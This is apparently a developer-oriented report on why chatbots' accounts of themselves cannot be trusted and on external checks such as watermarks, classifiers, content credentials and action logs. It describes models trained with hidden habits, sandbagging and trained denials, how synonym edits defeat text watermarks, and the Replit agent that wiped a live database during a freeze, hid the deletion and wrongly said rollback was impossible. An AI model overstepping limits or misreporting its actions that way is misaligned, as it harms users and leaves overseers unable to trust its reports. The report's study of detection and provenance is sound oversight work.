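| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
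| Other models about themselves, from the same questions (averaged) | 0.35 |

A chatbot's predictions about itself were no better a guide to its behaviour than its predictions about chatbots in general, or than competing chatbots' predictions about themselves. Asking about "you" changed the answers only on harmful behaviour, where models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. Larger models were no better at predicting their own tendencies, although the data do not rule out a small improvement.

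If a user asks, "Would you back down if I insisted you were wrong?", a chatbot will probably reply with a flattering description of AI assistants. A developer who has measured how often the chatbot actually backs down can put that figure in the system prompt or let the chatbot look it up. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a chatbot with access to a record of its behaviour could answer accurately without any introspection. In their tests, a separate model that read such a record predicted the original model's behaviour better than the original model did.

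### When training changes the behaviour

Training a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour, which leaves the description out of date. Blandfort and Pawar found this problem when they fine-tuned four models on records of what each one had done. The models got better at predicting the kinds of behaviour covered in those records, but not other kinds, and some of their predictions described how they had behaved before the training.

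Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that explanations can keep up with such changes under the right conditions. They recorded Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A". They then trained the model to state whether and how its answer would change if the hint were removed. During this training, they also penalised it for moving away from its original answers, a technique called *regularization*.

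The model's behaviour still drifted a little, so in some cases the explanation that had been right before training was wrong afterwards. In 79% of those cases, the trained model gave the explanation that fitted its new behaviour, though all its training examples described the old behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral judgements about people's stories, which could depend on whether the story was in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that could depend on the user's stated job or role. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

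Guo and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the network. They copied activations from one question into another and measured how much the answer and the explanation each changed. The two changes had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the explanation had come to depend on much of the same computation as the answer.

The models in the two studies had to report different things, which may explain why the results differ. Guo and colleagues' model had to explain its answer to one question, and it computes that answer while reading the question. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a rate, such as "I back down in 30% of cases", which describes many conversations. They suggest that no single run of the model contains that rate, but they haven't tested this explanation. In the meantime, a developer can use the penalty and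 measure the model's behaviour again after training.

These self-reports come closer than the other trained ones to what the shopper wants. He could ask, "Would you still have recommended this laptop if I hadn't mentioned travelling?", and the developer could check the reply by deleting that sentence and running the model again. The shop could do the same with its instruction to favour its own brand, and turn thousands of such checks into training examples. The trained model might then reply, "Without that instruction I would probably have recommended the lighter one."

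Even then, what-if questions can miss a cause. Suppose the brand instruction and the laptop's high place on the list would each have been enough to produce the recommendation. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the training examples would teach the model that neither mattered. The developer would have to remove both to detect their effect. Most users also just ask "why?", whereas Guo and colleagues trained and scored their models on fixed questions about removing one named cue. Their main results don't show whether the models stay accurate when they have to choose which causes to mention.

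### Explaining activations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe *features*, which are patterns in a model's activations that respond to a particular kind of text. For example, "city names" would be a good description of a feature that became active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris". The researchers took existing descriptions of features in Llama 3.1 8B, fed the features into various models one at a time and trained those models to produce the matching descriptions.

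On features left out of the training, Llama's descriptions of its own features scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with the existing descriptions. Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way to describe Llama's features, scored 70.3. An untrained Llama scored 40.1, and copying the description of the most similar feature scored 58.5. Training therefore taught both models more than copying could achieve, and Llama described its own features better than Qwen did.

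That advantage seems to come from similarity rather than from being the same model. A sister model, Llama 3 8B, did just as well, scoring 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9 at first but rose to 74.1 after the researchers aligned its activations with the smaller model's. This may also explain why Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. Their models saw only text, which any capable model can interpret, whereas Li and colleagues' models received the activations directly.

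The check in this study was less reliable than running a model twice, because automated tools wrote the reference descriptions, which can be wrong, and another model judged how well the new descriptions matched them. The judging model agreed with human judges about 81% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to explain the original, which they kept fixed, so strictly speaking the copy describes a model slightly different from itself.

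A shopper who asks why a chatbot recommended a laptop wouldn't learn much from hearing that a feature for city names had been active. Even if the model could describe that feature better, it would still have to work out which of its many features mattered. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict what happens when someone removes a hint from the prompt, which would be more useful to the shopper. They again report that models explained themselves better than other models explained them.

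### Reports of behaviour planted by researchers

Researchers can also check a model's reports about itself against habits they deliberately trained into it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of a Llama model and trained each to have a particular habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, that makes a copy describe its own habit when asked. A further round of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones.

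Researchers tried the adapter on 56 other models that had hidden habits and had been trained not to admit them. An AI investigator identified the habit 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% of the time with the next best tool. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten guesses about a model was right, so the 59% figure greatly overstates the reliability of a single report from the adapter.

False alarms are a concern. Some models *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below their ability. With the adapter attached, two such models reported sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, but similar models that didn't sandbag reported it in 15.8% of theirs. If one model in ten sandbagged, a single report would be right only about 19% of the time. That may justify a closer look, but it isn't enough to tell users that the model sandbags.

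Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the adapter on eight models, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five replies described the right behaviour. On average, the adapter succeeded on 39% of questions and their own method on 66%. The adapter's results varied widely between models, as it always detected one that slipped French phrases into English replies but never detected one that switched to French entirely when given a secret marker.

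When the adapter failed, it usually invented a behaviour instead of abstaining. In the French-switching model, at least 99% of the replies confidently described some other behaviour that the model didn't have. Across all eight models, such inventions made up 59% of the replies with the adapter and 29% with the new method. Kutsyk and Zieliński had a stake in the comparison. When they asked people to check the automated judgements, the gap shrank, but the adapter still invented more.

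The adapter may invent so much because every model in its training had a planted habit to report, so "I don't notice anything unusual" was never the right reply. The new method has a similar bias, since its practice replies begin with something like "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is". Both would probably benefit from including, as abstention training does, examples in which the right reply is to report nothing.

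These adapters are tools for checking a model before release, and neither study tested whether they help answer ordinary users' questions. Shenoy and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they would. Their adapter described a planted behaviour in 22% to 26% of replies if the behaviour was added after the adapter was trained, but in only 8% to 10% if it was already in the original model. Users mostly ask about ordinary traits of a finished chatbot, which would also already be in the model when the adapter is trained. Developers could still use an adapter to find possible problems, confirm them by testing, and put the confirmed facts in the system prompt.

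### When the model learns to deny everything

Rewarding a model for saying "I can't tell" may teach it to say so whether or not it's true. The clearest signs that chatbots can learn stock denials come from questions about their preferences and experiences. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) reports on 4,595 conversations with 115 models. DeTure asked each model what creative writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, had it write the piece, and then asked it to describe its "thinking" while writing. The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations, and 18.0% of the later descriptions contained a denial.

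Most models rarely denied anything, but several Qwen 3.5 models did so in 82% to 95% of conversations. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations, but gave a denial in 85% when asked to describe its experience. A model whose answers vary this much with the wording of the question probably isn't reporting a stable fact about itself.

The study doesn't show that the denials are false, because nobody knows whether the models have experiences. DeTure treats a denial as a misrepresentation and argues that a model trained this way can't be trusted to report on anything else. The conversations don't test that claim, because they include no questions about authorship or citations and don't compare the same model before and after training. An AI judge labelled the replies, and people checked a sample. DeTure, an independent researcher, wrote the preprint with Claude, which belongs to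 one of the model families in the study.

Other work gives a better idea of where the wording comes from. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traces it through the stages of training. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the huge body of text the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example conversations used for fine-tuning. The paper concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) proposes that later training suppresses certain claims a model would make about its own experience, though it will still readily make them about others.

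"I can't know whether I wrote that" could become a stock phrase in the same way. To prevent this, the developer can train on pairs, asking the same question in two situations that call for different replies:

- "Are these references real?", with search off and with search on.
- "Did you write this?", about an essay pasted from elsewhere and about a letter that the chatbot drafted a minute ago.
- "Did the shop tell you to recommend this?", with and without such an instruction in the prompt.

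Since the wording of the question is identical, the model can do well only by looking at the rest of its input.

The grader also has to distinguish an abstention from a false denial of ability. "I don't know whether this paper exists" scores 0, but "I can't check references" should lose 3 points at a threshold of 0.75 if the chatbot has search turned on. A grader that accepts both as modesty will train the chatbot to deny abilities it has.

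The share of training questions that the model can answer also matters. Suppose a model can answer 5% of them with 95% accuracy and cannot answer the rest. At a threshold of 0.75, its best possible average is 0.04 points per question, hardly more than the 0 it would get for always abstaining. If it can answer half of the questions, its best average is 0.4, so training rewards it much more for learning to tell which questions it can answer.

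### How people react when the chatbot sounds unsure

Even if the training works and the chatbot replies that it is fairly sure of one reference and unsure of the other five, the student may misuse the answer. She could skip checking the one it is fairly sure of, or take the careful reply as a sign that the chatbot has already checked all six.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment on how people make decisions when an AI system shows its uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the system more often, apparently without helping them spot its errors. Showing the uncertainty of the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. A more structured display of uncertainty about relations also lowered their confidence, but led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches.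 People who saw this display reported relying more on the system, including its statements of uncertainty, although they didn't agree with it more often.

The finding about single tokens conflicts with Bo and colleagues' result for law school questions, where highlighting uncertain words made people less likely to follow good advice. The tasks and displays differed, and either difference could explain the conflict. Developers can't assume that showing uncertainty will make users more careful, or even predict whether it will make them rely on the model more or less.

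Expressing moderate doubt may make a chatbot more convincing. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which people trusted a model most when it expressed moderate uncertainty. The paper also notes that well-calibrated confidence isn't enough to rule out over-reliance, which depends on how people act on that confidence. A chatbot might say "I'm fairly sure" only when it is right 95% of the time, but users might hear a guarantee or an admission that it is guessing. Exact figures would be clearer but can sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

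All of this evidence comes from factual answers and decisions, not from chatbots' claims about themselves. For a model that can't recognise its own writing, "I can't tell" is a safer reply to train than a hedge, because it gives the user no answer to accept. If the chatbot tells the teacher that it "probably" wrote the essay, she may remember the accusation and forget the "probably". "I can't tell" may annoy her, but it leaves her with no verdict to hold against the pupil.

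## Checking who wrote a text without asking the chatbot

If a chatbot answers "I can't tell", the teacher still has no evidence of who wrote the suspicious essay. Software can sometimes provide it. The table lists five methods that don't depend on a chatbot's answer about its own writing.

| Method | What a match shows | Why finding nothing proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Search of stored conversations | The product wrote this text in this account, on this date | The pupil may have deleted the chat or used another account |
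| Shared chat link | This conversation took place | There may have been others |
| Signed content credential | A named company's tool created or processed this file | Copying the text out of the file leaves the credential behind |
| Watermark detector | One company's model probably chose many of the words | The text may be short, edited or from another company's model |
| Statistical classifier | The style resembles AI writing | Some AI writing looks human |

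### Stored conversations, shared links and signed files

A search of stored conversations gives the clearest evidence, provided it includes the product's labels for who sent each message, because a user may have pasted the matching passage into the chat. The search should also cover shorter runs of words from the passage, because a few edits would prevent a match on the whole text. But the teacher's search covers only her own account, and if the company searched everyone's conversations for her, it would reveal one customer's chats to another.

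The pupil can instead send her a link to his conversation, which she reads on the company's own site. This is better evidence than a screenshot, which can be altered. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Provenance in the age of generative AI* (2023) includes a screenshot of a ChatGPT exchange that the author had rewritten in his browser. A link can still mislead her. If a chatbot wrote the pupil's essay, he could paste it into a new chat, ask for comments and share only that chat.

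A *content credential* is a note in a file's metadata that records which tool created or processed the file. The company signs the note with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the file without properly updating the credential, the check fails. Many companies use the same standard, called C2PA after the coalition that develops it. OpenAI adds these credentials to PDFs that users export from its supported tools, so if a pupil hands in such a PDF, the file includes a record that it came from an OpenAI tool. If the pupil copies the text into a word processor, the credential isn't copied with it.

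### How a text watermark works

A watermark is part of the wording, so it survives copying and pasting. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a watermarking scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, software uses the preceding text to choose a random-looking part of the vocabulary, the *green list*, and makes the tokens on it slightly more likely. The list changes at every step, so the same words don't turn up too often. A detector that can rebuild the lists counts how many tokens in a text were green.

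Suppose a text has *T* tokens, *g* of them green, and each green list contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary. Text written without the watermark should have about γ*T* green tokens. The detector measures how far the count is above that, in standard deviations, with a formula that *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) also uses:

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

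If half the vocabulary is green and 130 of 200 tokens in an essay are green, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so *z* is about 4.2. About one text in 75,000 without the watermark would score that high by chance. In a 40-token paragraph with the same 65% share, 26 tokens are green and the expected count is 20, so *z* is only about 1.9. About one paragraph in 25 without the watermark would score that high by chance.

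The developer chooses the value of *z* at which the detector reports a watermark. A threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked texts, or about ten of a school's 1,000 honest essays. A threshold of 4 would almost certainly flag none of them, but a text that is 65% green needs about 180 tokens to reach it, compared with about 60 for the lower threshold. These figures assume that each token is independent of the others, like a coin toss. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a detector should count each phrase only once.

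The watermarks now in use don't favour a fixed share of tokens in this way. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a key and the last few words settle choices that would otherwise be random, such as between "overcast" and "grey". Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published. OpenAI's own method, textGrain, prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities that average out to the model's original ones. The key selects a set, and the model draws at random from it. With both methods, the detector checks whether the words agree with the key more often than chance would explain.

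OpenAI chose this design partly to keep replies to the same prompt varied, but it may make edited text harder to recognise. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) prove in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* that, for very long texts, heavy editing can make textGrain undetectable even when an older scheme, in which the key alone decides each token, could still be detected. They attribute this to the limited number of probability sets rather than the extra randomness, because they could construct a toy scheme that was just as random but easier to detect.

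### How editing hides a watermark

When a pupil replaces a word, the new word is green only by chance. If he replaces a quarter of the tokens in the 200-token essay, the expected green share falls from 65% to about 61%, and *z* falls from 4.2 to 3.2. The actual drop is larger because each green list depends on the words before it. If each list depends on the previous four tokens, a token carries the watermark only when it and those four are all unchanged, which is true of about 24% of tokens (0.75⁵). The essay would then have about 107 green tokens, and *z* would be about 1.0.

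OpenAI's tests of textGrain show a similar drop. According to Antena 3's Romanian news report *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology, with a target of 1% false alarms. In another test on 400-token passages, it detected about 92% of unedited texts, 66% when a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% when a quarter were replaced.

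The table shows the results of the second test on 100 essays of 400 tokens each, 20 of them written by ChatGPT with a watermark. The assumed false positive rate is 1%, so the detector wrongly flags about one of the other 80 essays.

| Words the pupils replaced | ChatGPT essays found | ChatGPT essays missed | Share of unflagged essays that ChatGPT wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 2 | 2% |
| 10% | 13 | 7 | 8% |
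| 25% | 3 | 17 | 17% |

Before the test, the teacher knew that ChatGPT had written 20% of the essays. If the pupils changed a quarter of the words in those essays, an essay that the test doesn't flag still has a 17% chance of being ChatGPT's, so the result is almost no evidence that a pupil wrote it.

Even these figures favour the detector, because they assume essays on a subject that lets the model vary its wording. When OpenAI tested all 24 official EU languages on a range of topics, detection rates at 1% false alarms ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish, before it strengthened the watermark for the weaker languages. Factual statements leave the model even less choice. For example, only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the watermark can't affect the choice of word. Mathematics and code have the same problem. A detector for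 one company's watermark also can't identify an essay from another company's chatbot, however long it is.

A positive result can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, according to Anthropic. If a pupil writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word, even though the ideas and structure are the pupil's. If he asks Claude only to correct spelling and grammar, it may change too little for the watermark to be detected. The watermark also contains nothing that identifies the user or the conversation.

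### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

A classifier looks for stylistic features common in AI writing, so it needs no key and works on text from any company's chatbot. OpenAI released one in January 2023, trained on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic. It sorted texts into five groups, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated, with "unclear" in the middle. Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, warned that decisions shouldn't rest on the classifier alone (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023, *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*).

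OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier labelled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones "likely AI-written". OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy".

The 26% is the share of AI texts that the classifier caught, though it is sometimes mistaken for the classifier's accuracy. If the teacher runs it on 100 essays, 20 of them AI-written, it flags about 5 of the 20 and about 7 of the 80 that pupils wrote, so most of the pupils she accuses are innocent. Its accuracy, the share of all essays it classifies correctly, is about 78%, which is lower than the 80% a program would get by never flagging anything.

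Current classifiers are far better, and the leading ones in Desai and colleagues' tests almost never flagged a text written entirely by a person. On those figures, a classifier would be more useful to the teacher today than a watermark detector she can't access. OpenAI's page for educators still says that such tools cannot accurately identify AI writing, a claim that is now too sweeping.

One lasting disadvantage of classifiers is that developers have to estimate their false-alarm rate from tests on human writing, and the rate may not hold for other writers. A watermark's false-alarm rate follows from the randomness of its key, so a developer can calculate it in advance, whoever wrote the text. OpenAI warned in 2023 that its classifier could be extremely confident and wrong about text unlike its training data, and saw signs that it might flag pupils still learning English more often. Schools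 should therefore test a classifier on their own pupils' earlier work before using it.

### What users can check now

The companies have been slower to let people check text than to mark it. According to Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a text watermark ready for about a year but had not released it. The table shows what three companies offered by early December 2026, based mainly on their help pages.

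| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Who can check text | What anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT text in the EU; API customers anywhere can switch it on | Approved research and academic institutions | Images, audio and PDFs |
| Anthropic | Text from the Claude models it lists, worldwide | Approved organisations, including educational ones, and some businesses | Files with Claude's content credentials |
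| Google | Gemini app and website; probably also the API | No public tool for text from Google's hosted models | Images, video and audio |

The "probably" in Google's row is based on a thread on its developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* One reply, apparently from Google staff, said API text had no watermark and none was planned. The same person later checked with colleagues and said it did have one. A developer who builds on another company's model should get written confirmation of whether its API text is watermarked before stating it in a system prompt or help page.

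Google has built a provenance check into its Gemini chatbot, but only for images, video and audio. When a user uploads a file and asks, for example, "Is this AI-generated?", Gemini scans it for a SynthID watermark and reads any content credentials. It then bases its answer on these, which are better evidence than the model's impression of the file.

The feature has two weaknesses. Google announced that for videos, Gemini would scan for the watermark and also use "its own reasoning" to write its response. A user can't easily tell which parts of the response come from the scan and which are the model's guess, so the product should show the scan result separately, in fixed wording. The second weakness is that the check doesn't cover text. A teacher who has seen Gemini find a watermark in a photograph may paste in an essay, ask the same question and assume that Gemini scanned it too. Gemini should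 tell her that it can't scan text.

### The EU's marking rules

EU law is the main reason these companies now watermark text. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can read. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* states that this requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, and that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*.

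The code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how companies can meet the duty. It is voluntary, but Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* explains that a company that doesn't sign has to justify its own measures to the authorities. The law firm adds that the Commission has found no marking technique good enough on its own and expects companies to combine several. Pasted text can't carry metadata, so in practice identifying it depends on the watermark. The code of practice also exempts snippets of computer code and any output shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, so a chatbot can write a pupil's one-paragraph answer without marking it.

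Companies that sign must also provide a way to detect their marks. At present someone with access to every detector would still have to run them one by one. The code requires companies to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, and Freshfields, another law firm, lists four ways to do so:

- a standard public interface that passes each query to the right detector;
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use;
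- a shared detector run by a group of signatories;
- another solution that works about as well.

None of this guarantees that an individual teacher can run a check. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their access rules are consistent with the code, but the rules differ. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says educational organisations can apply, so her school might get access. OpenAI accepts institutions that study watermarks or how people understand the results, which would exclude a school that only wants to check essays. Anyone who gets access also has to trust the company's result, because only the holder of the secret key can run the test, as ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* points out.

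A developer whose product runs on someone else's model has its own duties to consider. Several developers on Google's forum read the Commission's guidelines as letting them rely on the model provider's watermark only if there is also a way to detect it, so they kept asking Google for a text detector. Anthropic tells businesses that build on Claude to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires of them.

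### Wording a result that settles nothing

Most checks on a school essay will end without a clear answer, so the wording of that result matters more than the wording of a match. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* wrongly tells users that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the image. Further down, it says that repeated alterations can make a watermark undetectable. Its separate category for unclear results is better because it gives reasons, such as an edit too small to leave a mark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) takes the safer approach of drawing no definite conclusion when OpenAI's tool finds no signal.

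It is much less certain whether users understand such a result. OpenAI offers detector access to researchers who study how people interpret provenance results, which suggests it doesn't consider the question settled. Two of Warren and colleagues' interviewees read too much into a confidence label and a link, and a teacher could similarly take "no watermark found" to mean that a pupil wrote the essay.

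Until someone tests the wording with users, a developer can at least state what the software looked for and what it could have missed:

> "We found no ChatGPT watermark in this text. That doesn't show that a person wrote it. Edited text, short text and text from other chatbots often have no watermark we can detect."

A match needs a similar limit:

> "This text probably contains wording chosen by ChatGPT. The result can't show whether ChatGPT wrote the essay, translated it or edited it, or who was using it."

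With the second result, the teacher has a reason to ask her pupil how he used ChatGPT, and he may have a good answer.

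## Showing users a record of what the system did

When a chatbot searches the web, edits a file or deletes data, the product's software carries out the action and can record it at that moment. A user who wants to know what the chatbot did, or what it based an answer on, can then read this provenance record instead of asking the chatbot.

### The rollback that worked

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's AI *agent*, a model that does tasks by calling tools such as a terminal or a database. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). According to PC Gamer, the agent first told him that the database appeared empty and that something must have happened to it. It didn't say that it had deleted the data until he asked directly.

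The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. It gave a technical reason, that its command had dropped the existing tables. In a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a *rollback*, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, impossible in this case. He tried it anyway and it worked. (Fortune says he recovered the data "manually", which may only mean that he started the rollback himself.)

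Dropping a table removes it from the live database but doesn't affect a copy saved elsewhere, so the agent's expert-sounding reason didn't settle whether the data could be recovered. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups and a one-click restore, according to TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database*.

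A log of commands would have shown Lemkin the deletion and its time as soon as he noticed the empty database. It wouldn't have shown whether he could still recover the data, so he also needed a list of saved states with a restore button beside each one. Replit describes such a control in its documentation. The user picks a *checkpoint*, a snapshot of the project, and a dialog lists what the rollback will affect before the user confirms it. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, also describes a preview that runs the old code with the old data in a temporary environment, so a user can see that the missing records still exist before restoring anything.

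The right answer to "can I undo this?" has changed since then. Replit's November 2026 documentation says that a checkpoint rollback never touches the live database, which has its own restore tool with a default window of seven days. An agent that learned the 2025 answer would now make the opposite mistake. One Replit page says that a rollback leaves the development database alone unless the user selects it, but another says that the database returns to its earlier state along with the files. The dialog is a better guide than either page if the software generates it from what that particular rollback will do.

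Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement. Challenging it would only have produced another generated answer, and he would have learned more by looking at the checkpoint history.

### What to put in the record

*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that keeps a record of its actions on the user's own computer. The software adds one line to a plain-text log for each action and never changes or removes earlier lines. Each line lists the tool, its inputs, the time, the run, the model in use, and the files read and written. The software also stores a *fingerprint* of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. If a results file no longer matches its fingerprint, the file has changed since the software took the fingerprint.

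The table extends this list to the questions that users ask.

| What the software records | A question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, with inputs, results and errors | "Did you send the email?" | Whether the email said the right thing |
| Searches, with the results returned | "Did you look these references up?" | Whether the results support the answer |
| Files read and changed | "What did you do to my project?" | Whether the changes were good ones |
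| Memories placed in the model's input | "What did you know about me?" | Whether a memory changed the answer |
| Model version | "Is this the model I used yesterday?" | Why two versions answer differently |
| Instructions in force | "Did the shop tell you to favour its own brand?" | How much the instruction mattered |
| Saved states and what each can restore | "Can I undo this?" | Whether anyone can reverse effects outside the product |

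The result of a tool call is as important to record as the call itself. If a chatbot calls an email tool and the tool returns an error, a log that lists only calls will seem to confirm the chatbot's claim that it sent the email.

Users will also rely on what the log doesn't contain. A missing email entry shows that the chatbot didn't send an email only if every tool that can send one writes to the log. Gaps are likely where one agent hands work to another. In *K-Dense BYOK*, the software reconstructs the second agent's steps afterwards from that agent's own records, rather than recording them as they happen. It fingerprints the agent's files when it collects them, so a matching fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed since collection. The interface should state this beside those entries.

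### Lines written by software and lines written by the model

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do and sorts the links in a record by their origin. The software running the agent records *instrumented* links, such as which command produced which output. A person or another model adds *inferred* links afterwards, such as a judgment that a passage supports a sentence. The agent supplies *declared* links, including the citations it writes. The survey ranks declared links as the weakest because nothing guarantees that a cited passage backs the claim.

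Many agents also display reasoning text while they work, which users can easily mistake for a log. Wang and colleagues treat it as text the model wrote, not as an observation of the computation behind the answer. A model can cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a memory it never mentions. Replit's agent, for example, said it panicked when queries came back empty. A log could show that some queries returned nothing and that the deletion came next, but not that the agent panicked. The agent may have produced that explanation because people often explain their mistakes that way.

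Reasoning text is still useful if the interface labels it as the agent's own account. A user can compare it with the log and see, for example, that the agent wrote "I'll run the tests first" but didn't run any.

Products often mix logged facts and AI-written text in one display. A Replit checkpoint shows a timestamp, which files or features changed, and an AI-generated description of what the agent accomplished. Replit advises users to review the descriptions to understand what changed. But a description such as "Fixed the login bug" is the agent's claim about its own work, and it could be wrong. Each checkpoint also creates an entry in Git, a system that stores the exact changes to every file, so a programmer can check the description against the changes. For other users, the checkpoint could list the changed files first and put the description underneath, marked as written by AI.

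A user in a dispute with the company also has to trust whoever keeps the log. The descriptions of the recording systems in Wang and colleagues' survey did not mention signing or other protection against later changes. *K-Dense BYOK* uses a *hash chain*, in which each entry normally contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the links after it. Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild it, unless the user or a third party has kept a copy of the latest fingerprint.

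### Memories and instructions behind a reply

Suppose a shopping chatbot has stored three notes about a customer: he travels for work, he likes small screens and he owns a cat. Software adds all three to the model's input, and the model recommends a light laptop. A display headed "Memories that shaped this reply" would overstate what is known, because nothing shows that the note about the cat affected the recommendation.

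*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) describes a recorder that logs when the system creates, changes or deletes a memory, what a memory search returned, and which text the software then placed in the model's input and where. These entries show that the model received a memory, but not that the memory changed the reply, so a safer heading for the record would be "Notes the chatbot had when it answered". Users can still spot an out-of-date note and delete it.

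The developer can test whether a note affected the reply by rerunning the request without it, as with the shop's brand instruction. Because replies vary, each version has to be run several times. For three notes, five runs with all of them and five with each one left out add up to 20 runs. This is practical as an occasional test or when a user asks, but hardly for every reply.

Wang and colleagues point out that a memory can also influence an answer without justifying it. If the customer no longer travels, the note may be why the chatbot recommended a light laptop, but it isn't a reason for him to buy one.

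Instructions are harder to list than memories because they can come from several places during a task. Programmers often put rules for coding agents in files with names like AGENTS.md. According to *Memorix* (2026), the agent's software loads such a file automatically and in full before work starts, and the file can pull in others. A rule file in a subfolder takes effect only when the agent opens something in that folder. *Skills* are packaged instructions for particular jobs. The model at first receives only their names and short descriptions, then fetches the rest of any it selects as relevant. A list of all the rule files in a project would include some that the model never received. The record should list the files the software loaded, when it loaded each one, and which version it used.

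OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) publishes the system message for codex-1, the model behind the first version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The message requires Codex to run every test that an AGENTS.md file prescribes, even for a simple change to documentation. A programmer who wonders why a spelling correction set off a long test run can find the likely reason there. When instructions conflict, an AGENTS.md file deeper in the folder structure overrides one higher up, and a direct instruction from the user overrides both.

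However, OpenAI wrote the published text in May 2025, and the model may have received a different prompt for this programmer's task. Willison found that Claude seemed to follow instructions missing from its published prompt. The record for each task could identify the version of the system prompt used and link to the published copy.

### Terminal logs and test results

When Codex finishes a task, its answer includes linked citations to lines in files and in the terminal, the text window where it runs commands. If it claims that all tests pass, the programmer can open the citation and read the test output. In its system card for Codex, OpenAI says it trained the agent to provide this "verifiable evidence of its actions". VentureBeat reported that the later GPT-5-Codex still provided logs, test results and citations with its tasks.

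The software records the terminal output, but the model writes the citation. The published system message tells Codex to name the file or piece of output, to give the line numbers and make sure they are correct, and to cite only material directly relevant to the words before the citation. Codex could still cite the wrong lines. Software can check that the lines exist and aren't blank, but it can't easily check that they support the claim, so the programmer has to read them.

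The citations may not cover every step, although OpenAI says they let users "trace each step taken". The model adds citations only where it finds them relevant, and a step it leaves out of its answer may have no citation. The full log is a better place to look for steps the agent didn't mention. A passing test shows only that the code passed that test, and OpenAI tells users that they still have to review all the code themselves.

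### "31.30% of users abandon their sessions"

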